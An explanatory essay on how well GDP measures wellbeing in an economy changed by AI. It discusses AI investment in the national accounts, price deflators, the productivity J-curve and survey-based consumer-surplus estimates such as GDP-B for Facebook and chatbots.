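# Measuring wellbeing beyond GDP in an economy transformed by AI

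## The 2015 claim and what GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments and central banks use it to guide policy, and newspapers often report its growth as a sign of whether life is getting better. Economists have objected to reading GDP that way for as long as the figures have existed. AI gives them new reasons to object, because many AI tools cost their users little or nothing and may take over work that people now do for pay.

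*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), by two computer scientists and a physicist, contains an early statement of the worry that GDP may measure an AI-based economy poorly. The paper lists research that might help society gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the harms. It accompanied an open letter of the same title from the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit with Tegmark as its president, and more than 8,000 people signed the letter. Among the short-term priorities, the last of four examples under "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact" is "economic measures". In two sentences, Russell and colleagues wrote that measures such as real GDP per capita possibly "do not accurately capture the benefits and detriments" of economies that rely heavily on AI and automation, which would make these measures "unsuitable for policy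 purposes", and that research on better metrics could help decision-makers. They proposed no measure of their own and gave no example of a benefit or harm that GDP misses.

The whole claim is qualified by "It is possible", and it concerns a kind of economy that no country had in 2015. "Unsuitable" is still a strong word, because an incomplete measure can be useful for a good deal of policy. The neighbouring examples in the list give some idea of the detriments Russell and colleagues had in mind. They worried that automation would concentrate income in very few hands, and they pointed to the links between unemployment and "unhappiness, self-doubt, and isolation". GDP per capita is an average, so it cannot show how concentrated income is, and it does not measure unhappiness.

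They cited one source, "Secular stagnation? Not in your life" (Mokyr, 2014), a seven-page chapter by Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University. It is mainly a reply to colleagues, including Larry Summers, Paul Krugman and Robert Gordon, who thought that slow growth would last. Most of it is about microscopes, new materials and genetic engineering. Near the end, Mokyr asks why economists are so gloomy if the inventions are so good. Part of his answer is that they look at aggregate statistics like GDP per capita, which suit a "steel-and-wheat economy" better than one where information is the most dynamic sector. A new information good may cost a great deal to design and almost nothing to copy, so it tends to add little to measured output even when people benefit a lot from it.

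Mokyr skips a step there, because cheap copying matters to GDP only if it lowers the price. GDP counts things at their prices, so if a company can charge a high price for something it copies for nothing, those sales still count. His other example of a missed benefit does not depend on copying. Telecommuting and driverless cars could spare workers hours in traffic, but output and productivity statistics would not include that benefit.

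The chapter has much less on harms. Mokyr writes that people may lose as workers what they gain as consumers, since the high-technology sector employs few people, the rewards often go to a handful of winners, and demand for medium-skilled labour falls. He does not argue that GDP misses those losses. (GDP per capita would not show them if profits rose by as much as wages fell, but that is a limit of averages.) He also remarks that much new technology will only offset the damage done by older technology, above all climate change. This comes closer to a fault in the accounting, because GDP counts spending on repair as output without having subtracted the damage. Mokyr does not estimate how much GDP misses or conclude that it is unsuitable for policy; Russell and colleagues drew that conclusion themselves.

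In a later posting of the document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) thank Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT with a long interest in the subject, for feedback. He also signed the open letter, and later helped develop GDP-B, a proposed measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. It is unknown whether he influenced the two sentences on economic measures.

### The claim as an argument

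Taken apart, the two sentences contain four claims:

1. GDP misses large benefits of AI.
2. GDP misses, or miscounts, large harms of AI.
3. GDP is therefore unsuitable for policy.
4. Better measures would improve decisions.

Every statistic leaves something out, so the first two claims depend on whether the omissions are large. Missed benefits make GDP understate wellbeing and missed harms make it overstate wellbeing, so a country with plenty of both could have a GDP figure that is about right by accident. In that case, a new measure that added the free benefits but not the harms would be a less accurate guide to wellbeing than GDP.

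Whether GDP is unsuitable depends on the policy. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* separates its use in managing the economy from its misuse as a measure of wellbeing, and gives a simple example of how it helps in managing the economy. If output falls by £100 billion, and each extra pound of public spending raises GDP by £2.50, the government needs to spend £40 billion to make up the loss. A happiness survey could not give a finance minister that figure. Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner defend GDP on wider grounds in their Brookings Institution paper, *GDP as a measure of economic well-being*. They conclude that changes in real GDP do a reasonable job of capturing changes in economic wellbeing, with one important exception, the things people do outside the market. They would keep GDP as a major statistic, improve it, and develop other measures alongside it.

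A well-known commission supports the last claim. It began examining the limits of GDP in 2008 under the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Amartya Sen, and Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes its warning that "if our measurements are flawed, decisions may be distorted". This is plausible, but the "may" matters because a better number improves a decision only if the people deciding look at it and would otherwise have chosen differently.

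### What goes into GDP and what stays out

The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. If a baker buys flour for $1 and sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the cost of the flour. US statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending: household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

*The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) traces GDP to a report to the US Senate that Senator Robert La Follette requested in 1932. He wanted more federal spending to end the Great Depression, but nobody had the data to plan it. The Department of Commerce borrowed Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, to lead the work. His measure, national income, added up commodities and services at market value, as GDP does,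 but unlike GDP it then subtracted the machinery and other capital used up in making them.

Economists distinguish nominal amounts, measured in the money of each year, from real amounts, which are adjusted for changes in prices. Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, estimated that nominal income paid out to individuals fell from $81.1 billion in 1929 to $48.9 billion in 1932, a drop of 40 per cent. Prices were falling too, so each dollar bought more. He used the official cost-of-living index to estimate that the purchasing power of that income fell by perhaps 25 per cent. If income falls to 60 per cent of its old level and prices fall to 80 per cent, real income is 60/80, or 75 per cent, of what it was. Real GDP is calculated the same way, by dividing nominal GDP by a price index called the deflator, so any error in the deflator causes an error in real GDP. Kuznets did not much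 trust the index he used, which covered only urban wage earners and took its weights from a survey fifteen years old.

Unpaid work is the oldest omission from GDP. A childminder's fee counts towards GDP, but the same care given free by a grandmother does not. The Conversable Economist's *What's the Value of US Household Production?* (2017) calls this "just a matter of accounting", because GDP requires a market transaction. That rule is a convention with exceptions, and statisticians have changed what they count before. Kuznets left out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, about $2.7 billion in 1930, but today's national accounts, the official system from which statisticians compile GDP, include an estimate of it.

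GDP also excludes leisure. If everyone took an extra month off and produced less, GDP would fall, however much they enjoyed the month. Free goods are also left out, at least directly. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) explain in *GDP-B* that national accountants enter these goods at a price of zero, so any quantity of them has a value of zero. An hour spent using a free encyclopedia or chatbot therefore adds nothing to measured household consumption.

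Kuznets's best-known warning, as *Measuring the economy* quotes it, is that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". In the passage Policy Research in Macroeconomics quotes, he objected to people assuming that a 30 per cent fall in national income meant a 30 per cent fall in productivity and a matching fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income was twice "as well off". Such statements, he wrote, needed "a host of 'ifs'". He also complained that people read more precision into a definite number than it has, which is more dangerous when opposing groups are fighting over it.

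In a 1937 passage, Kuznets also wished for estimates that would subtract what a more enlightened society would call "dis-service", including spending on armaments. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* takes the passage from Diane Coyle's history of GDP. Official statisticians did not adopt his approach.

The general complaint was already some eighty years old when Russell and colleagues made theirs, and it applies to an economy of steel and wheat as much as to one full of AI. But AI could change the size of the gap between GDP and wellbeing. GDP misstates the level of wellbeing, but its growth rate may still be a fair guide if the uncounted part of life stays in step with the counted part. If AI moves a lot of value between the two, in either direction, the growth rate becomes misleading as well.

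### When a phone absorbs a camera

Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate this shift in value with an example they credit to notes by the economist Hal Varian. In the first period, a consumer buys a digital camera at price *p* and a simple phone at price *q*. Both wear out by the end of the period. In the second period, the consumer replaces them with a smartphone that includes a camera and costs *q*, the same as the old phone.

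Consumer surplus is the value a user gets from a good minus what they pay for it. Suppose the camera is worth *v* to the buyer and the phone is worth *w*. Surplus is (*v* − *p*) + (*w* − *q*) in the first period and *v* + *w* − *q* in the second, so each buyer gains *p*, the price of the camera. Spending falls from *p* + *q* to *q*, so measured GDP for these two goods drops by the same amount that consumers gain.

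The values *v* and *w* cancel out, so it makes no difference how much the buyer likes photography. This holds only for people who used to buy cameras. Someone who thought a camera was worth less than *p*, and never bought one, now gets one included in a phone and gains *v* without any change in spending. There must have been many such people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped 121 million digital cameras in 2010 and 24 million in 2016, and that smartphone sales rose from 297 million to 1.5 billion over the same years. The number of photos taken in a year rose from 350 billion in 2010 to an estimated 2.5 trillion in 2017.

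The example doesn't describe the whole economy, though, because it covers only two goods and ignores what happens to the money saved. A buyer who no longer needs a $200 camera may well spend the $200 on restaurant meals, in which case total spending and GDP stay flat while the consumer gains. GDP still misses the gain, but this is a smaller error than falling when consumers are better off. In a country that imports its cameras, even the original drop in GDP is smaller, since GDP excludes imports.

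The other correction concerns the deflator. The smartphone costs the same as the old phone and does more, so its price has in effect fallen. If statisticians measured that hidden fall in full, they would record the smartphone as equal to a phone and a camera at the old prices, and real GDP for the two goods would return to where it was. With invented numbers, a $200 camera worth $250 to its buyer and a $300 phone worth $500, the results look like this:

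| Per buyer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus from the devices | $250 | $450 |
| Spending on the devices | $500 | $300 |
| Spending on the devices, plus meals bought with the saving | $500 | $500 |
| The same, at old prices with full quality adjustment | $500 | $700 |

With both corrections, real GDP rises by $200, exactly the buyer's gain. The error in this case is in the price index, so the concept of GDP does not need to change.

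In practice, many statistical agencies were slow to adjust price indexes for smartphone quality. The US consumer price index already adjusted for the quality of mobile data plans, but it did not adjust for the quality of phones until January 2018, long after phones had begun to include cameras. The UK started in 2011, and many countries still made no such adjustment when Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported these dates. The usual technique, hedonic adjustment, uses market data to estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a product. It works poorly when the features that matter keep changing, as they do with phones. It also requires a price, and a service that was free from the start has no earlier price for statisticians to adjust downward.

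## How AI appears in GDP and productivity figures

A good deal of AI has a price. Companies buy chips to run it, other companies rent time on those chips, and some households pay for a subscription. The national accounts record all of these payments, but the US accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). AI spending is included in broad categories alongside office laptops and ordinary software, so anyone who wants to know how much AI adds to GDP has to estimate it.

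### Following the money

The biggest AI-related entry in GDP so far is investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Some of this spending would have happened without AI, so the amount above its 2015–2022 trend, 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, is a better guide to the boom. Investment in computers grew fastest, at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026).

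Most of the equipment is imported, so it adds much less to GDP than to investment. If an American company imports a $30,000 chip, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 as an import. The subtraction only removes spending that was counted as investment but didn't pay for US production. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 per cent of the above-trend spending (about 90 per cent for computers but only 10 per cent for construction). Subtracting them removes about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 and leaves 0.3. His simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, which also allows for effects such as higher interest rates, similarly shows that the data centre boom by itself has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as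 much to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

All such figures depend on what economists count as AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that big technology companies' capital spending includes plenty that isn't AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment were only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, and much of the rest was for warehouses and delivery.

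Developing AI counts as investment even when nobody sells the result. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a telephone company that builds its own AI customer service system. If the research is worth $50 and the software another $50, statisticians add $100 to GDP.

Household spending on chatbot subscriptions counts as consumption in GDP, but most use has been free. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service as of May 2025, against some 400 million weekly users, or fewer than one in 25.

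AI that firms buy is the least visible in GDP. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, like the baker's flour. The AI provider adds $25 of value and the software company adds $75, so GDP is $100, the same as if the company had written all the code itself and charged the same price. If the tool saved the company a lot of labour, the saving becomes part of its profits and can't be told apart from the rest.

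Carpinelli and colleagues expect the services from new data centres to soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. The forecast assumes early-2026 prices and utilisation, and depends on sales to final users at home and abroad. Sales to American firms will count towards GDP only through what those firms then sell.

### Productivity so far

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked, so it inherits any error in real GDP. If AI is making firms more efficient, the effect should eventually appear in this measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper that the Federal Reserve published in November, reports that the effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the paper attributes this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Carollo and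 colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it may already be slightly out of date.

Other evidence is more favourable but no firmer. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that, since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the overall economy. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found fairly steady trends in all three groups. They add that exposed industries may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with higher productivity and less use of labour and other inputs, though the result weakened when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

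Carol Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, gives a much larger figure, writing that software and software research account for about half of the growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. She takes this as a sign that AI has already had a very large effect. But the calculation covers all software, including a lot that has little to do with AI, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on AI's contribution.

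The large gains in experiments don't add up to more partly because a task is only part of a job. Highfill and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 per cent faster. But if a programmer spends a fifth of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the saving is a tenth of the week, and even that may bring no gain if the project is waiting for a customer's approval. AI use is also limited. In 2023 fewer than 4 per cent of US businesses used AI to produce goods and services. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey shows the share rising, but it records whether a firm uses AI, not how much. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

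The main reason AI has had little measured effect on GDP and productivity is probably that its actual effect has been small, but the figures could also miss real gains in three ways.

### Services without a good price index

Suppose the software company in the example cuts its price from $100 to $80 because AI has made the work cheaper. If the price index reflects the cut, real output stays the same and productivity rises, because fewer people are doing the same work. If the index stays flat, real output appears to fall by a fifth. This may matter soon, because in a second paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), Highfill and Samuels find that industries using AI more tend to charge less.

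Better quality at the same price causes the same problem, and in services it is hard to observe. Diane Coyle gives an example from British telecommunications in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025). The official price index had been flat for ten years while the data flowing over the networks grew enormously, and telecoms engineers told the statisticians that the index was nonsense. Coyle and others tried several methods and found price falls of between 40 and 90 per cent, depending on whether they weighted services by revenue or treated every byte of data as equal. Neither approach is obviously right. The correction still added 0.2 percentage points a year to GDP growth, a large contribution for one service.

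AI itself may be the extreme case of falling quality-adjusted prices. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tracks the lowest price of a model at a fixed level of performance on standard tests. The price per token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell by about 97 per cent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by about 94 per cent, and a dollar bought some 16 times as much as a year before. Official statisticians treat quality-adjusted falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year as outliers. The paper estimates that US spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, and that real AI output, calculated with the new deflators, grew by more than 2,000 per cent.

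A model that does 16 times as much on a test for the same money does not produce 16 times the economic value, and Korinek and McKelvey say the link is uncertain. Adopting their deflator would also change GDP little where AI is an intermediate input, because a lower price index raises the real output of the firm that makes the tool and lowers the real value added of the firm that uses it by about as much. Official software prices have been rising. Carollo and colleagues suggest that new AI features may be part of the reason, and if so, some of the measured inflation is really quality improvement.

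Many public services have no price, so statisticians value their output by the cost of the inputs. If AI lets a benefits office process a million claims a year with 80 clerks instead of 100, output measured by staff numbers falls by 20 per cent, even though the office handles as many claims as before. Nakamura (2020), in *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.*, notes that the US accounts treat much of hospital care and education in a similar way, because non-profits and governments provide them, and that these are growing parts of the economy. Some countries count pupils and operations instead, but a count of operations doesn't show whether more of them succeeded.

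### Growth weighted by spending

Even with perfect price indexes, a technology can contribute less to measured growth as it becomes cheap and plentiful, because real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending. If a good makes up 1 per cent of spending and its quantity grows by 50 per cent, it adds 0.5 percentage points to growth. If it gets so cheap that its share drops to 0.1 per cent, the same 50 per cent increase adds only 0.05 points.

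GDP is designed to value things at their prices, so it leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Measuring that surplus requires other methods.

This effect has hardly begun for AI. A product's share of spending shrinks only when its price falls faster than purchases grow, and spending on AI computing has more than doubled each year. But the choice of prices used to calculate growth already matters a lot. In 2024, spending on AI computing was about 0.3 per cent of US GDP. If households had bought all of it as final consumption, a 2,000 per cent rise in quantity would have added about 6 points to real growth at 2024 prices, and less than 1 point at the far lower prices of 2025. The US formula averages the two. The 6-point figure is not a credible estimate of the gain in living standards, but it illustrates how badly ordinary growth calculations handle prices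 that fall this fast.

### The productivity J-curve

The third possibility concerns timing. In "The productivity J-curve" (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a technology like AI needs a lot of investment that statisticians don't record. A firm has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who does what. This work creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, but it takes workers away from making things to sell.

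A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of output a year. It buys an AI system and moves 10 workers to reorganising the firm. Sales fall to 90, but true output is still 100 if the new ways of working are worth what those 10 workers would otherwise have produced. The next year, all 100 workers do ordinary work again and produce 105 units because the firm is better organised.

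| | Before | Reorganising | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 105 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 17 per cent (105/90), while actual productivity stays flat and then rises by 5 per cent. The dip and climb in the measured line form the J. The final measured level is correct, but the figures understate growth during the changeover and overstate it just afterwards, which is a reason to distrust them in both periods.

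The accounts already cover part of this investment. If the 10 workers had spent the year writing software, statisticians would have tried to count it, as with the telephone company, but they leave out training and reorganising. A harder problem is that a firm whose reorganisation achieves nothing also has measured output of 90. During the dip, statisticians cannot tell from the figures whether a hidden investment is valuable or has failed, so anyone disappointed by AI's effect on productivity can say that the gains are still to come, and they may be right. Soto and colleagues cite the J-curve to make the point that earlier technologies of this kind took years to show up.

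### Economists have had this argument before

From the mid-2000s, productivity growth slowed in the US and many other countries, just as smartphones and free online services were spreading. Some people concluded that the slowdown was an illusion and that the statistics were missing the new products. Syverson, who later co-wrote the J-curve paper, looked into this and was not persuaded. The economist John Cochrane quotes his summary, which has four parts:

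- The slowdown happened in dozens of countries, and its size had nothing to do with how much they produced or used digital technology. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, heavy users should have had a bigger one.
- By then the slowdown had cost the US at least $2.7 trillion in "missing output", and estimates of the consumer surplus from internet technologies came nowhere near that.
- For mismeasurement to explain even a modest part of the gap, the true growth of the digital industries would have had to be several times what the data showed.
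- Measured national income had run ahead of measured output since 2004, as it might if firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away. But this began before the slowdown, and the extra income was mostly profit rather than wages.

In 2020 Leonard Nakamura, who had recently retired from the Philadelphia Fed, argued the opposite, that the accounts could understate real growth by 2 percentage points a year or more, and that the error had grown by close to 1 point this century. In one of his examples, Amazon sells a book for less than a shop does. The usual method treats the lower price as a sign of worse service, even though many customers prefer delivery. They also drive to the shops less, so they spend less on petrol, which lowers GDP. Nakamura calls his evidence "very incomplete" and says his main message is that uncertainty has risen.

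Syverson and Nakamura disagree less than they seem to. Measurement error can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if the error grows, because a constant error lowers measured growth equally before and after. Syverson asked whether it grew enough to account for the drop after the boom of the late 1990s. Nakamura measures from before that boom, to include the whole effect of the internet. It is quite possible that the statistics got gradually worse from the early 1990s and that productivity growth also really slowed in the 2000s. On the slowdown itself, I think the evidence favors Syverson, because Nakamura shows many places where growth could go unmeasured but offers much less evidence of how much does.

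This evidence doesn't settle the question for AI, because Syverson's data predate chatbots and a technology that does people's work may behave differently from one that mostly informs and entertains them. But his tests still apply. If AI has large uncounted gains, the gap should be wider in the countries and industries that use it most, and its size has to be plausible. One per cent of US GDP is now about $340 billion, more than the total of $219 billion spent on AI computing in 2025. Uncounted benefits of that size are possible, since people can value a thing far above its cost, but they would have to be demonstrated, and a small measured effect is not evidence for them.

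### Repairs to the accounts

Countries compile GDP under the System of National Accounts (SNA), and its 2025 edition classifies AI as a distinct type of software. It also recommends that statisticians record data as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. Countries will adopt the new rules over the next few years. Coyle had hoped for more, and in the podcast interview she calls the change "very incremental". One gap she names is organisational capital, a company's knowledge of how to arrange its work, which is much the same as the uncounted investment in the J-curve.

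Coyle and Poquiz list other gaps in the data. Surveys record whether firms use AI but not what they spend on it or which services they buy. When prices vary by customer, there is no clear price to put in an index. Job titles hide changes in the work. If a newspaper employs fewer reporters and has its editors check AI drafts, the statistics will show only a fall in the number of journalists. Coyle and Poquiz propose asking workers about tasks and time, and using customer ratings and performance tests to judge the quality of services. They add that the cost of producing data is a poor guide to its value, which changes as the AI trained on it improves.

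Corrado agrees with much of this but thinks the new software category is already "next to useless". Companies now build AI into existing products, such as Microsoft Office, and it is unclear whether the result is AI software or just a better Office. She would rather have statistics by business function, such as marketing, research or transport, to show where firms are reorganising. She supports treating data as an asset and worries less about how to value it, because data has many uses and the errors tend to even out across old and new data. She also defends total factor productivity, the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Coyle and Poquiz complain that it doesn't show how AI saves money. Corrado replies that it will still capture the savings, which is true as long as the price indexes are sound.

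*Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, an article the Office for National Statistics (ONS) last revised in September 2026, sets out a more modest plan for Britain, an account that would bring AI activity together in one place while keeping to the core rules of the national accounts. The ONS has chosen the relevant product categories but has not yet published a total. It still has to decide how much of each category is AI, and which country should count an asset when the asset, its owner and its users are in different countries. Highfill and colleagues describe the same first steps for a possible American account. Such an account could show how much AI a country produces and how fast that production is growing. It would not change the figures for the benefits office or the reorganising firm, because correcting those means changing how statisticians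 measure the organisations that use AI.

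## Valuing free and cheap AI tools: consumer surplus and GDP-B

Even perfect national accounts would record a free chatbot at its price of zero. To measure what it is worth, economists have to study its users instead of its sales. In the main research on AI so far, they ask people how much money they would take to stop using it.

### Paying people to give things up

Consumer surplus is the value of a good beyond what its user pays. Economists normally estimate it from how sales respond to prices, but a service that has always been free has no price changes to study. They can instead offer users money to give it up for a while. The smallest payment a person would take is their willingness to accept (WTA). By offering different amounts to different people, researchers can trace a demand curve, the share of users who would keep the service at each amount. The method also works for paid goods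 because, as Nguyen notes in *What is generative AI worth?*, people who give up a product no longer have to buy it. If a subscription is worth $50 to someone and costs $20, their WTA is $30.

Researchers could ask what people would pay to keep a service, but the answers are usually lower than the amount people would accept to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA), and for free digital goods the gap can be very large. Some people who are used to getting a thing free give a low figure in protest. WTA is the standard choice for things people already have, but it has no natural ceiling, because people can ask for more money than they could ever pay.

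Some estimates of the value of free digital services are hard to take literally. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, collected about 65,000 hypothetical responses and found median values of $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. The medians for all eight categories they tested add up to more than $32,000, over half of US GDP per person at the time. They suggest that many people need search and email for their jobs, which may help explain the high values. The question was also about losing every search engine at once. They trust year-to-year changes in the values more than the levels.

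### GDP-B and the Facebook experiment

GDP-B turns these valuations into a growth rate. In the simpler of its two versions, the total-income method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues define total income as

*T* = market spending + *m*

where *m* is the payment that would compensate users for losing the free good. They use nominal GDP for market spending. Growth between two years is then

GDP-B growth = (*T*₁ / *T*₀) / *P*

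where *P* is the rise in the GDP deflator, so that 1.31 means prices rose by 31 per cent.

In 2016 and 2017, researchers asked 2,885 American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in exchange for a set sum between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one in every 200 participants, and monitored whether those who had agreed to quit stayed off the site for 30 days. A participant who lied therefore risked giving up Facebook for too little money or missing a payment they would have preferred.

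The median WTA was $42.17 a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $32.53 to $54.47. At $506 a year for each of 202 million US users, *m* was about $102 billion in 2017. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so *m* was zero then and *T*₀ was that year's GDP of $11.51 trillion. Adding the $102 billion to 2017 raises growth over the period from 28.82 to 29.50 per cent, a difference of 0.68 percentage points, or about 0.05 points a year.

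The paper's other method, which starts from consumer surplus, gives 0.11 points a year. It treats Facebook's arrival as a fall in price from the reservation price, at which nobody would use it, to $506, the median user's valuation. The gain per user is half the difference, like the triangle under a demand curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the reservation price by extending a straight line through the survey answers to the point where nobody would keep Facebook. This gave $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,790 in 2017 dollars, and a gain of $1,143 per user. That gain is a little over twice $506, so the effect on growth is also a little over twice as large.

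The reservation price is not much better than a guess, though. The line leaves out the $1 and $1,000 offers. With them included, the reservation price is $8,126 and Facebook adds about 0.37 points a year. A rule of thumb from a study of breakfast cereal gives a reservation price of $780 and about 0.01 points a year. The total-income method avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it.

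Real payments do not remove all doubt either. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, made similar offers to nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries in 2022. Five of the eight authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. The median valuation was $31 a month, and the US total was $137 billion a year. The researchers selected 381 people to deactivate their accounts, but only 113 did so and got paid. Many may have missed the emailed notice or given up on the process, which took at least eight clicks. Some may also have decided the sum they had accepted was too low.

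### What users say AI is worth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the approach to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would go without all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for a month from the next day in return for a payment. The offers took seven values from $1 to $500. Each person saw one amount, and nobody received any money. (The printed questionnaire has "any AI tool" instead of "all AI tools", which some people may have read as giving up just one.)

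They then fitted a curve to the answers:

share who keep AI at payment *p* = 1 / (1 + (*p* / *M*)^*b*)

*M* is the median, the payment at which half of users would give up AI. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the share who would keep it falls as the offer rises. The mean WTA is the area under this curve up to $500, the highest offer. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 gives the yearly total.

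| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean WTA per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

An update by Nguyen puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so all of the increase since then came from new users. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by Collis, gave an older estimate of $97 billion for 2024. It used the same $98 a month per user with 82.3 million users, so the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion also came only from having more users.

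The growth of almost 50 per cent between the two surveys is probably overstated. The number of users comes from a separate survey, and the July 2025 total uses its February 2025 figure of 48 per cent of adults. By August the share was 55 per cent, which would raise the 2025 total to about $133 billion and bring the growth closer to 30 per cent, unless use had also risen a lot by March 2026. The totals are also too low because they leave out users over 64.

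### How a few answers decide the total

The mean is about 11 times the median, which suggests that a minority of users account for most of the value. It also makes the total very sensitive to the $500 cutoff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cutoff conservative, since some people would refuse more than $500, but they do not give totals for other cutoffs. These can be worked out from their published mean and median, which together imply an exponent *b* of about 0.41. When *b* is below 1, the curve falls so slowly that the mean grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

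| Value used for each user | Per month | US total per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, capped at $250 | $76 | $105 billion | own calculation |
| Mean, capped at $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion | published |
| Mean, capped at $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion | own calculation |
| Median | $11.48 | $16 billion | own calculation |

Each doubling of the cap raises the total by more than 60 per cent, and the survey answers cannot show which cap is right, because nobody received an offer above $500.

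The median gives a far smaller figure. The Facebook study used the median to limit the influence of extreme answers. By the same measure, AI is worth about a sixth as much as Facebook was in 2017. The published totals for the two are therefore not comparable.

A total should in principle use the mean, since it has to include the people who value AI most. Twelve per cent of respondents refused even $500. If their answers are sincere, they alone bring the average to at least $60 a month (12 per cent of $500) and the total to at least $83 billion, whatever the shape of the curve, so $16 billion is much too low. However, the fitted curve implies that about 18 per cent would refuse $500, so it probably overstates the highest valuations.

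A lot therefore depends on why those 12 per cent said no. Some may earn their living with AI. Others may have disliked the idea of the deal, or clicked "no" without much thought, which is easy to do in a survey with no money at stake.

$172 billion is about 0.5 per cent of US GDP. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it would add roughly 0.15 percentage points a year to GDP-B growth. The median would add about 0.01 points. The higher figure would matter for a country whose productivity grows by 1 or 2 per cent a year, but the lower one would be smaller than ordinary revisions to GDP.

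The choice also affects who seems to benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers receive most of the gains, because the surplus far exceeds the $14.2 billion that AI companies were expected to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025. This conclusion holds if the surplus is $83 billion or $172 billion, but not clearly if it is $16 billion. The rise over time depends less on the choice. Based on medians, the total rose from about $4 billion to $16 billion between the two surveys, faster than the published increase.

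### Objections to GDP-B

One objection to GDP-B is that GDP measures production, so the value users get does not belong in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this is why a further measure is needed. That is a fair reason to measure consumer surplus, but a weaker reason to add it to GDP. GDP counts bread and water at their prices and omits the surplus on them, which for water must be enormous. GDP-B therefore adds the full value of a free good to a total that leaves out the surplus on nearly everything else.

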